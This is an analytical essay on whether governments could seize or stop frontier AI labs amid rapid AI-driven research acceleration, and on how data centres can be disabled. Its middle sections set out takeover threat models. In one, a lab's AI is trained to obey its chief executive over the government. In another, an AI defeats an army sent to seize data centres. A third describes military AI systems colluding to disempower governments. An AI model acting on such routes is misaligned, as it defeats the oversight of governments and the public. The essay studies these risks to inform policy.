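The government would still need the automated researchers to obey. A model trained to refuse certain military work might also refuse to help build a successor that lacked those limits, and the government would need skilled people to retrain it. That group could be very small, though, and officials would have a better chance of persuading or replacing ten people than a thousand. A smaller staff would also have fewer people who might stop an insider from taking control of the system.

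### When to act

A government that seizes a lab while the lab still depends on its researchers risks leaving it unable to function. If the government waits until the lab can run without them, the lab's AI may be strong enough to help the lab resist. The same progress makes researchers less necessary and the lab harder to seize, so the period when a government could both take over a lab and run it may be short or may not exist.

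OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, a view he calls reluctant (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). Both dates fall near the end of the period in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the government to launch its own project. If all three timelines are roughly right, officials will be deciding whether to intervene just as the staff's leverage is disappearing.

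Waiting would be difficult even for a government that understood this. jhallard notes that political incentives favour acting now, and news of a Chinese advance would make waiting look reckless. Officials would also have to judge how much a lab still depended on its people. The lab largely controls the information they would need, and OpenAI publishes some of its figures voluntarily. The government could easily move too soon if it relied on the share of code written by AI, and could be months late if it waited for a lab to announce full automation.

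Officials could reduce the risk by preparing for a takeover without attempting one. They could place their own engineers in the labs, keep secure copies of models and build good relations with the researchers they would most need. A clear foreign threat might help persuade those researchers to stay, as fear of a German bomb led many scientists to join the Manhattan Project. Schneier on Security's proposal to turn failed labs into national laboratories might also appeal to researchers who care more about a public mission than about shares. However, a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion is unlikely to be failing or for sale.

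These preparations would help most if automation took years, because the government could learn how a lab worked while the lab still depended on it for permits, chips and power. If the last stage of automation took only a few months, officials might still be debating whether the lab needed its researchers when it no longer did.

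## Could a lab outrun or overpower its own government?

A lab might escape its government's control because its AI improves so quickly that every order comes too late, or because the lab becomes strong enough to ignore an order that comes in time. Outrunning a government is much easier than overpowering it. Late in 2026, outsiders got some evidence of how fast the leading labs are moving.

### How fast are the labs improving?

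From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

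The public case for this estimate depends mostly on one index. AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, so models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

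METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

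A pseudonymous blogger offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. In a reply to METR on a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger suggests that this may be the same one-off gain, reaching Anthropic a year later, since each lab has sped up once and the industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It found that acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, a set of programming problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

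METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic merely adopted a better training method late, it should continue at roughly its new pace in 2027, but if its models are doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising.

Anthropic expects the pace of AI progress to rise. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which it meets when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce more acceleration. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on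 what it had observed from current models. Anthropic has not published the evidence behind this forecast.

Nobody can say exactly when the pace of progress doubled, or whether it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past that threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the company's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the pace hadn't quite doubled. A law that gave officials new powers once the pace had doubled would invite the same dispute over small differences, and the research would continue during the dispute.

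The evidence from OpenAI is instead about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" is a score that falls as its predictions improve. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He accepted that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed that (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). METR's analysts calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

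The sevenfold figure for OpenAI does not show that its AI is becoming capable seven times as fast, because models with similar loss can differ in ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, mostly because of later training. A sudden fall in loss can also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, much of the drop came from accumulated research taking effect together. METR's figure of about two for Anthropic is more useful for judging whether a government can keep up, because it concerns what the models can do.

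### What officials can see

Under existing rules, officials learn little about the models that labs use only internally, where the acceleration is easiest to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models could still be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. nostalgebraist thinks the acceleration is visible in public data too, but officials relying on that data would still see each model late.

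METR saw much more than any official is known to have seen, but Anthropic set the terms of its access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted use of those models or of Anthropic's internal systems. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR could report this but had no power to make Anthropic go through with the check.

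Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. That would give officials the missing evidence, though the evidence would describe the lab as it was in October.

Getting more current information requires having someone inside the lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring labs to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Whether this helps the government depends on what the evaluators may tell it, and how soon. They would be little use in a fast-moving emergency if the company's lawyers had to approve everything they reported.

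A lab may also be slow to notice its own acceleration. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. Most of its measurements are of finished models, so they reflect research done months before. The company also warns in the filing that, as Claude takes on more of the work, parts of the company may become too hard for any group of people to understand and control. Officials who depend on the lab to warn them would learn of an acceleration even later than the lab did.

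### What a delay costs

Suppose a lab's AI is improving *k* times as fast as it used to, and the government takes *T* months to stop the lab. By then the lab has made as much progress as it would have made in *k* × *T* months at the old pace. METR estimates that *k* is about 2 for Anthropic today. A value of 10 would mean an intelligence explosion.

| Delay | Progress at *k* = 2 | Progress at *k* = 10 |
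|---|---|---|
| One day, longer than Anthropic took to obey the June order | 2 days | 10 days |
| 30 days, the longest period of early access under the voluntary framework | 2 months | 10 months |
| Eight weeks, about as long as the Supreme Court took over the steel mills | Nearly 4 months | About 18 months |
| Seven months, from Anthropic's designation in February to the appeals court's ruling in September | 14 months | 70 months |

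Even at the faster pace, a government loses almost no ground if a lab obeys its order within a day. A seven-month delay would be ruinous, because it would allow as much progress as seventy months at the slower pace. That is the gap between February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and December 2026. A government that far behind would be dealing with a system its experts had never imagined testing.

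The seven months in 2026 did no such damage, because the dispute was about military contracts and nobody had ordered Anthropic to stop its research. If someone had, the first week of the case might have mattered more than its length. A lab that has to stop while it sues loses seven months, but delays the government by only a day. If a judge suspends the order, the lab can continue until the final ruling. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute reached opposite decisions on whether to suspend the government's action during the case. Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring emergency orders to stay in force during an appeal.

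The delay also starts well before any order, when a lab's progress speeds up and nobody outside has noticed. METR began work on 12 August and published 12 weeks later, on 5 November. If its estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in more than five months at the old pace. Officials would then need time to read the findings, argue about them and find a legal basis for acting.

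The formula uses a constant *k*, but *k* would change as the system improved itself. If it rose steadily from 2 to 10 over seven months, the average would be 6 and the lab would make 42 months of progress, most of it in the second half. If a government waited for better evidence, the lab would gain much more ground in the last weeks of the delay than in the first.

Anthropic has promised a pause that would give officials slightly more time. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it is hopelessly inadequate (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers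 an optimistic assumption, the pauses would add up to 84 days. Older models can also keep working on the research during each pause. Two weeks is still long enough for the government to send an order like the one in June, if somebody tells it that a new model exists.

### Could the pace reach ten times?

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. A lab's progress depends on more than its researchers, so this estimate does not show that *k* has passed 10. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a much larger gain in research labour could merely double the pace of progress.

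A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two have contributed equally to progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms require experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour if the number of chips is fixed. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates roughly ten times the labour. She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the figure the staff reported.

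By the same rule, to raise *k* to 10 without more chips, a lab would need over 100 times as much research labour as it had before AI assistance, which is far more than 12. Cotra thinks the gap could shrink quickly, because each improvement in the models adds labour for the next, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* arrived at a similar kind of growth by counting AI workers. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

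Tom Davidson, who also studies intelligence explosions, drew a more cautious conclusion from METR's findings. They persuaded him that full automation of AI research is nearer than he had thought, but only moderately raised his confidence that progress would then keep accelerating (Davidson, *Updates from METR report*, 2026). A lab has already doubled its pace without running short of chips for experiments, which is evidence against economists who expected a shortage to slow progress immediately, though it could still do so later. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in larger training runs, which extra research labour cannot supply. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

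At *k* = 2 or 3, a government with good information and emergency powers could probably keep up with a lab, but one that relied on ordinary litigation would fall a year or two behind. At *k* = 10, a government would have to stop the research within days and settle the legal questions afterwards.

### From a lead to power

A lab could outrun its government without being able to defeat it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes how one could lead to the other. For the past couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up research, the leader might still be only a few months ahead, but it would make far more progress in those months. If research ran ten times faster (*k* = 10), a three-month lead would be worth 30 months at the old pace.

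Cotra thinks people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already need it to find and repair flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Financial auditors, the police and armies may come to need it too. If one lab's system, such as Claude, became far better than every other, she warns, people might have nothing except Claude itself to defend them against Claude.

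If the state buys the leading system, its army and police come to depend on one company. If the system were trained to obey the company's chief executive over the chain of command, it would appear to serve the government while actually serving the executive. The lab might instead keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra considers this plausible if progress is fast enough, but doesn't specify how fast it would need to be.

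Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of AI, makes the stronger claim that liberal democracy would survive superintelligence only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to. He imagines that a Pentagon research agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president orders the army to capture the data centres, and the AI defeats the army. Congress demands that the agency hand over the system, and the agency refuses. Dickens thinks the same would happen whether a company, a democracy or a dictatorship built the system.

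Researchers call a lead large enough to overcome all opposition a decisive strategic advantage, and Dickens expects superintelligence to confer one by strong default. He bases his claim about the army on arguments that a hostile AI could defeat humanity, and applies them to an obedient AI. This is reasonable, since an AI's ability to win wars doesn't depend on who gives the orders. But his scenario begins with a finished superintelligence that can already beat an army. A real government would have some time before that, and how much would depend on how quickly a lab could turn intellectual work into force.

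### What thinking can't do by itself

Of the ways a lab could challenge its government, cyber operations require the least besides thinking. A far stronger successor to Mythos might break into networks faster than their owners could repair them. A lab that could shut down banks or military communications would have a powerful threat to bargain with, but it wouldn't be able to hold territory, and soldiers could still seize its offices without working radios. Victims of a cyberattack can also recover. The Stuxnet worm reached machines with no internet connection at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

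Persuasion depends entirely on other people. A lab wouldn't need to win over the public if it could persuade a president not to give an order, or convince a few generals that the order was illegal. It could start with lawful lobbying, backed by a lot of money and better advice than its opponents had. Persuasion requires no factories and could work quickly if the right people gave in. But Cotra's example of an AI that can persuade us of virtually anything is hypothetical, and officials who felt pressured could consult a rival lab's model or stop listening.

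Designing weapons is mostly intellectual work, but making them usually takes a lot of industry. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, took about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while most of the money went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A superhuman AI might design a weapon that needed much less industry, as some biological weapons do. But pathogens kill indiscriminately, so they would be more useful to a lab that wanted to threaten the country than to one that wanted to run it. Any new weapon would also need testing, and even a superhuman designer would have to wait for the results.

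Manufacturing is the hardest step to hide or speed up. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, but it had workshops across the country and a government that wanted the drones. An American company working on that scale would need suppliers, buildings and permits, and someone would ask why it was ordering so many explosives, motors and guidance parts. Robots could eventually replace the suppliers and their staff, but existing factories would have to build the first robots.

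Physical work takes longest when a lab has the least time for it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and *k* is 10. It has 30 months of extra progress in its designs, but only three months to build anything before the rival has an AI as good as the one the leader started with. That is little time to equip an army. To get more time, the leader would have to sabotage its rivals or persuade someone to shut them down.

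The lab wouldn't need factories if the state had already built the weapons and put the lab's AI in charge of them. This makes dependence the more plausible of Cotra's two routes. But Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the military's own computers. A lab that wanted to turn such a model against the government would have to train it to do so beforehand and get it past the department's tests.

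A lab could gain power over its government without weapons, and perhaps without breaking the law, simply by refusing to supply the next version of its AI. At today's pace, the military could manage for a while with an old model or buy from someone else. If progress were ten times faster (*k* = 10), a six-month-old model would be as outdated as a five-year-old model is today, and an army facing enemies with newer AI might agree to almost anything to get an update.

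### What stands in a lab's way

A frontier system depends on large data centres, and the government knows where they are. Officials could order the companies that own them to disconnect a lab, have a utility cut off the electricity or, as a last resort, damage the sites. Dickens's AI might defeat soldiers who came to capture a data centre, but it would first have to survive the months in which an engineer could turn it off. A copy of the weights smuggled abroad would not help much without a similar number of chips there.

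The ability to cut off a lab protects a government that acts early. A government that had already handed its air defences and power grid to the lab's AI would find this much harder to do, because cutting off the lab would also disable those systems. A government would be in a much better position if it kept essential services on other systems, including some that run without AI.

Rival labs are another obstacle. nostalgebraist describes OpenAI pulling ahead in 2024 and Anthropic later overtaking it, so one lab has already lost its lead. A government that feared the leading lab could ask the next best for help, and the rival would have strong reasons to agree. If AI were improving quickly, the rival's AI might be much weaker than the leader's, but the state would add its own police, courts and soldiers, and could give the rival the leader's chips. This protection fails if the leader's advantage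 grows too quickly for this help to arrive in time, and Cotra thinks there is a good chance that it would.

The lab's employees might also refuse to help. Using an AI to defy the government would be much more alarming than a disputed military contract, and staff who learned of it could leak it, resign or block access to the AI. This safeguard weakens as AI takes over their work, because a leader might then need only a handful of loyal people.

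The AI may not obey anyone. Cotra worries that systems running the American and Chinese armies could cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems had different aims. A chief executive who gave a superintelligence control of weapons would take the same risk as a general who did so. A sensible executive would therefore want far more confidence in the system before using it against a state than before using it to write software. But an executive who thought a rival or the government was about to strike first might not wait for that confidence.

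Together these obstacles make it unlikely that a lab could conquer the United States at anything like the current pace. They are much weaker against a lab that the government already depends on, because the lab's leaders could get most of what they wanted by bargaining.

### Cotra's two remedies

Keeping several labs level with one another would prevent any of them from dominating, but Cotra argues that this would be hard to arrange and that a tight race leaves each lab less time to make its AI safe. She prefers two other rules.

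The simpler rule would require a lab to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Officials, rivals and the public could then see what the lab had, and defenders could buy the same tools the lab might use against them. The rule would also help with a weakness in the government's existing powers, which work mainly through customers and releases and so barely affect an unreleased system with no customers.

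Selling access to the model would still leave the buyers weaker than the lab, because they would get only answers while the lab kept the weights, the chips and the staff. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing as the public does. Buying access alone wouldn't narrow that gap, but a government could narrow it by reserving chips for its own use.

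The rule would also spread dangerous abilities, because requiring labs to sell models like Mythos to everyone would make them available to criminals as well as auditors. Requiring labs to offer them only to the government and to vetted companies and researchers would keep much of the benefit at less risk. Even this version would need to define when a lab is "using" a model, since a lab training new versions every few days could otherwise claim that each was only an experiment.

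Cotra's other rule would require labs to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. This rule could still work after one lab had pulled far ahead, when compulsory sales might come too late. If the lab's AI refused to help it defy a court, the lab might be unable to use even an enormous lead against the state.

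Much would depend on who told the AI what the law was, and on gaps like the one Amodei saw in surveillance law. A model trained only to obey the law would do whatever a legislature or an emergency decree permitted. If the president and the courts disagreed, its training would determine which it followed, settling in advance a question that constitutions leave partly open. The rule therefore gives better protection against a company that becomes too powerful than against a government that does.

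Dickens also considers an AI that refuses any order that would violate people's liberties. He points out that a small group would still control its training, so the public would need a way to audit that training before the group became too powerful to inspect. He doesn't find it obvious how anyone would write or enforce such a law.

Both of Cotra's rules would need an outside party to check that labs complied. Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models, and this could provide some of the evidence. But the company would own the records, and the chief executive is one of the people the rule is meant to restrain. METR has had more access than most outsiders, but it still had to let Anthropic decide what the public could read. It has also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticizes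 redactions, a risk that an inspector with a legal right to enter would not face.

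## How easily can data centres be put out of action?

Whoever holds a frontier AI system has to keep its computers running, and a drone or missile can wreck the buildings that house them. Armies attacked data centres repeatedly in 2026, which gave good evidence of how much damage such attacks do and how long repairs take. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary cloud sites in war zones. A leading American lab is harder to stop because it has more sites, much farther from any enemy, and can keep copies of its models at several of them.

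### Why they are exposed

Fences and guards keep intruders out of a data centre but do nothing against drones and missiles (Axios, *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). Connor Martin, who studies the security risks of new technologies, attributes this vulnerability to the buildings' size, their fixed locations and the way their systems depend on one another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, he puts the average data centre at about 100,000 square feet, and those that train frontier AI can be far larger. The first plan for Stargate UAE, a campus that Iran has openly threatened, covered ten square miles. Most data centres stand above ground, where they are hard to conceal, and they cannot be moved to another country as bombers can.

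A data centre also depends on local power, water and data links, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. AI increases this dependence, because a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, and some larger sites use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Most sites have generators that can keep them running through a blackout, but these wouldn't help if the building itself were damaged.

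Replacing a site takes a lot of money and labour, and the owner may not be able to buy the same chips again. Before 2026, analysts had few attacks from which to judge how long recovery might take. Microsoft had reported that Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles in 2022 at Ukrainian government data centres. But *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025), which called for better protection, used an accident as its main example of physical damage, a 2021 fire at a French company's site that took about 3.6 million websites offline.

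### The Gulf

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted Amazon because it supports the American military, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banks and payment companies lost services. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

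Attacks also hit computing facilities in Iran. On 11 March a strike damaged a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the army and the Revolutionary Guards, and some soldiers were paid late. Emily Harding describes the episode in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Also on 11 March, an Iranian outlet close to the Guards published a list of 29 more technology sites that Iran might strike.

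Amazon's customers had paid for some protection against this kind of loss. The company divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that should not all fail together. A customer's data should survive a fire or power cut in one zone if there is a copy in another. In Bahrain, the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what this arrangement could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

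On 15 September, after more than six months of work, Amazon announced that it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It said it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain but was still trying to restore two UAE sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that they could still copy out.

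### Russia and Ukraine

On 25 September Russia struck the Solomianskyi district of Kyiv, killing at least three people and injuring seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). The attack on data centres there cut off the internet for 100,000 households, and Ukrainian companies began moving their data abroad. Russia argued that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site, according to Morales's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (2026).

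Ukraine retaliated in the second week of October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. A fire at Sasovo, one of Yandex's five large sites, forced the company to suspend operations there (KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*). Drones also knocked out parts of the Kaluga campus, the country's largest at 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware (*Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*). The third site was in Vladimir (DCD, *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*).

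Russians had trouble sending email, paying for things and finding their way around. Later that month Ukraine also hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm run by the social network VKontakte. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cited experts who thought the repairs could take months or years.

Ukrainian strikes in October hit sites holding about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, but most services were running again a month later, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex had restored access to about 97 per cent of the affected cloud data and had permanently lost the rest. The newspaper Kommersant expected full repairs to the buildings to take much longer, up to six months.

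NBC News counted 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, repeats that figure and calls it conservative. The number has risen since. On 18 October someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia, although the arsonists were probably after equipment for the Starlink satellite network. On 2 December Russia's defence ministry said it had hit a data centre in Dnipro, according to *Россия ударила по ЦОДу и логистическим центрам на Украине* (2026) on the Russian news site Infox.ru.

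### How far the attacks resemble one on a frontier lab

None of these attacks hit a main training site of a leading lab. The Amazon sites in the Gulf mostly served banks, shops and government offices. The nearest case is Yandex, whose three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine struck. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which American export rules make hard for Russia to replace. But a university close to the Kremlin puts Russian AI three to five years behind American and Chinese AI, so the strikes had very little effect on the global AI race. The whole Kaluga campus also draws only about a twentieth as much power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

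Distance protects the American sites too. Virginia Tech's *Expert* (2026) pointed out that the Gulf strikes did not threaten American data centres or their users. An enemy that fired missiles at Indiana would also start a war with a nuclear power. Vogt and Kollars think that keeping most data centres inside the United States or China protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

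A location deep inside a well-armed country does not guarantee a data centre's safety. Kaluga and Vladimir are both within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, which has some of the densest air defences in the world. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and used them to attack bombers thousands of kilometres from the front, and Rough could easily imagine the same method being used against data centres. The Vilnius arsonists did not need aircraft. The military historian Phillips O'Brien expects attacks on data centres in conflicts that fall short of war (OBrien, *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, 2026). An untraceable attack would carry less risk of retaliation, but saboteurs would struggle to disable many large sites at once.

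### What a lab would lose

If an attack destroyed OpenAI's Abilene campus, and with it a third of the company's computing power, OpenAI would still have its model and researchers. But it would progress more slowly until it got more chips.

How much a strike on data centres slows AI research depends on whether people or AI systems do the research. Ajeya Cotra's rule of thumb, which treats labour and computing for experiments as equally important, gives a rough estimate. If people do the research, losing a third of the chips slows it by about 18 per cent, because the strike leaves the labour intact. If AI does the research, the labour runs on chips too, so the pace falls by a third. A lab therefore becomes more dependent on its data centres as AI takes over research from its staff.

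Faster progress also increases how much a lab loses in each month of repairs. If the repairs took six months and the lab was improving its models at twice the old pace, with people still doing most of the work, it would lose about two months of progress, measured at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, with AI doing the work, it would lose 20 months. A rival that had been three months behind, and was moving as fast as the leader had before the strike, would catch up in nine months if the leader replaced none of its chips. This arithmetic ignores any acceleration along the way, but it shows that a single successful attack could change which lab was ahead without stopping either.

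The model is much easier to save than the computers. A model of a trillion numbers, at one or two bytes each, fits on an ordinary hard drive, and some cloud companies already hold copies. But the lab has to keep its copies far enough apart, since Amazon's Bahrain customers lost data even though the region had several zones. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, so a lab worried about spies may not want many.

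A half-trained model can survive as well. While training a large Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware, but it kept its chips doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the latest save. This suggests that slight disruptions don't have long-term effects on training, although Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* warned that they could. If an attack destroyed the building, the lab would lose the work done since its last save at another site, and then the time it took to find enough chips to continue.

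Some labs can already divide one training run between sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres. Each site works on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies of the model have learned. This wastes some computing power because the links between buildings are slower than those inside them, but losing one site slows the run without ending it. Using more sites would make a lab safer, but it would also waste more computing power and leave the lab with more buildings to guard.

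The hardest part of recovering from an attack would be finding replacement chips. Computing is so scarce that a lab has little reason to keep a large site idle as a backup. Its best reserve is the machines that run its models for customers. If the lab controlled these machines, it could switch many of them to research within days, though it would lose revenue and might break contracts. Machines that cloud companies use to sell the lab's models would be harder to get back. In a national emergency, the government might also give the lab a competitor's chips.

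To halt such a lab completely, an enemy would have to disable most of its large sites at about the same time and keep them disabled. No attack in 2026 came close to that. The next section, on deterrence, covers whether a rival state would settle for slowing the leader down.

### Cutting the power, or sending the police

A home government can stop the same computers without destroying anything. Its officials know who owns the sites, can visit them, and can give orders to the utilities. They can also act on all the domestic sites at once. Anthropic rents its computing from a handful of companies, so a few orders issued in one afternoon could cover most of it.

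| | Foreign strike | Home government cuts the power | Home government sends police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites within reach | Those that weapons or saboteurs can get to | Every site on home soil | Every site on home soil, given enough officers |
| State of the chips afterwards | Many destroyed | Intact | Intact |
| How long the stoppage lasts | Months, or until the lab finds other chips | Until someone restores the power | As long as the police stay |
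| What the government that acts can gain | A slower rival | Bargaining power over the lab | The machines, and perhaps a copy of the weights |

Cutting grid power wouldn't immediately shut down every data centre. Backup generators will keep many sites running for a while, and some campuses, including Abilene, have their own power plants. Officials would have to order the owner to shut the data centre down as well as ordering the utility to cut the power. If the owner refused or delayed, police could make sure that the machines were switched off and stayed off. They could also stop staff from removing equipment or wiping the disks.

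A government could reverse a power cut within hours or days, but not an air strike. That makes a power cut easier to order on weak evidence, because a mistake would do much less damage. The stoppage would also be easier to end. A judge could order the power back on, or the lab could offer concessions, as Anthropic did in June to get its models back on sale.

American officials would need a legal basis for a shutdown order, which existing law doesn't clearly provide, and they would depend on the host government to enforce it at a data centre in the Gulf, where they couldn't send police. But a lab whose computers are mostly in the United States is more vulnerable to being shut down by its own government than by a foreign air force. Its own government could turn off nearly all of its computers and keep the chips, while a foreign enemy could destroy only some of them, at enormous risk to itself.

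### What protection would cost

Companies can protect themselves to some extent by spreading their work over more sites, storing copies in distant regions and installing their own power supplies. They can also practise moving work between sites in an emergency, which Bloomberg Government found they have rarely done under real conditions. Stronger buildings might withstand small drones. Putting the chips underground would help against larger weapons, but a buried data centre would still depend on power, water and data links from the surface. Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that operators could do very little about a bomb from an F-16.

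Air defence costs little compared with the data centres it would protect. A Patriot battery, the American army's main system for shooting down missiles, costs about $1 billion with its interceptors. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $50 billion to build and fill with chips, so a battery would add about 2 per cent to the cost. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas. The running costs could be a bigger problem, since a Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million and the drones that hit the Gulf sites cost a tiny fraction of that. Guns and small interceptor drones are cheaper ways to stop a slow drone, but they cover less ground and can't stop a ballistic missile.

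The harder problem is the shortage of air-defence batteries. The United States already needs them for its bases and allies, and in September Geo News carried a report that American weapons stocks would take five years to recover from the Iran war. A battery assigned to a campus in Texas is unavailable to an airfield in Japan, so the government has to decide which sites get one.

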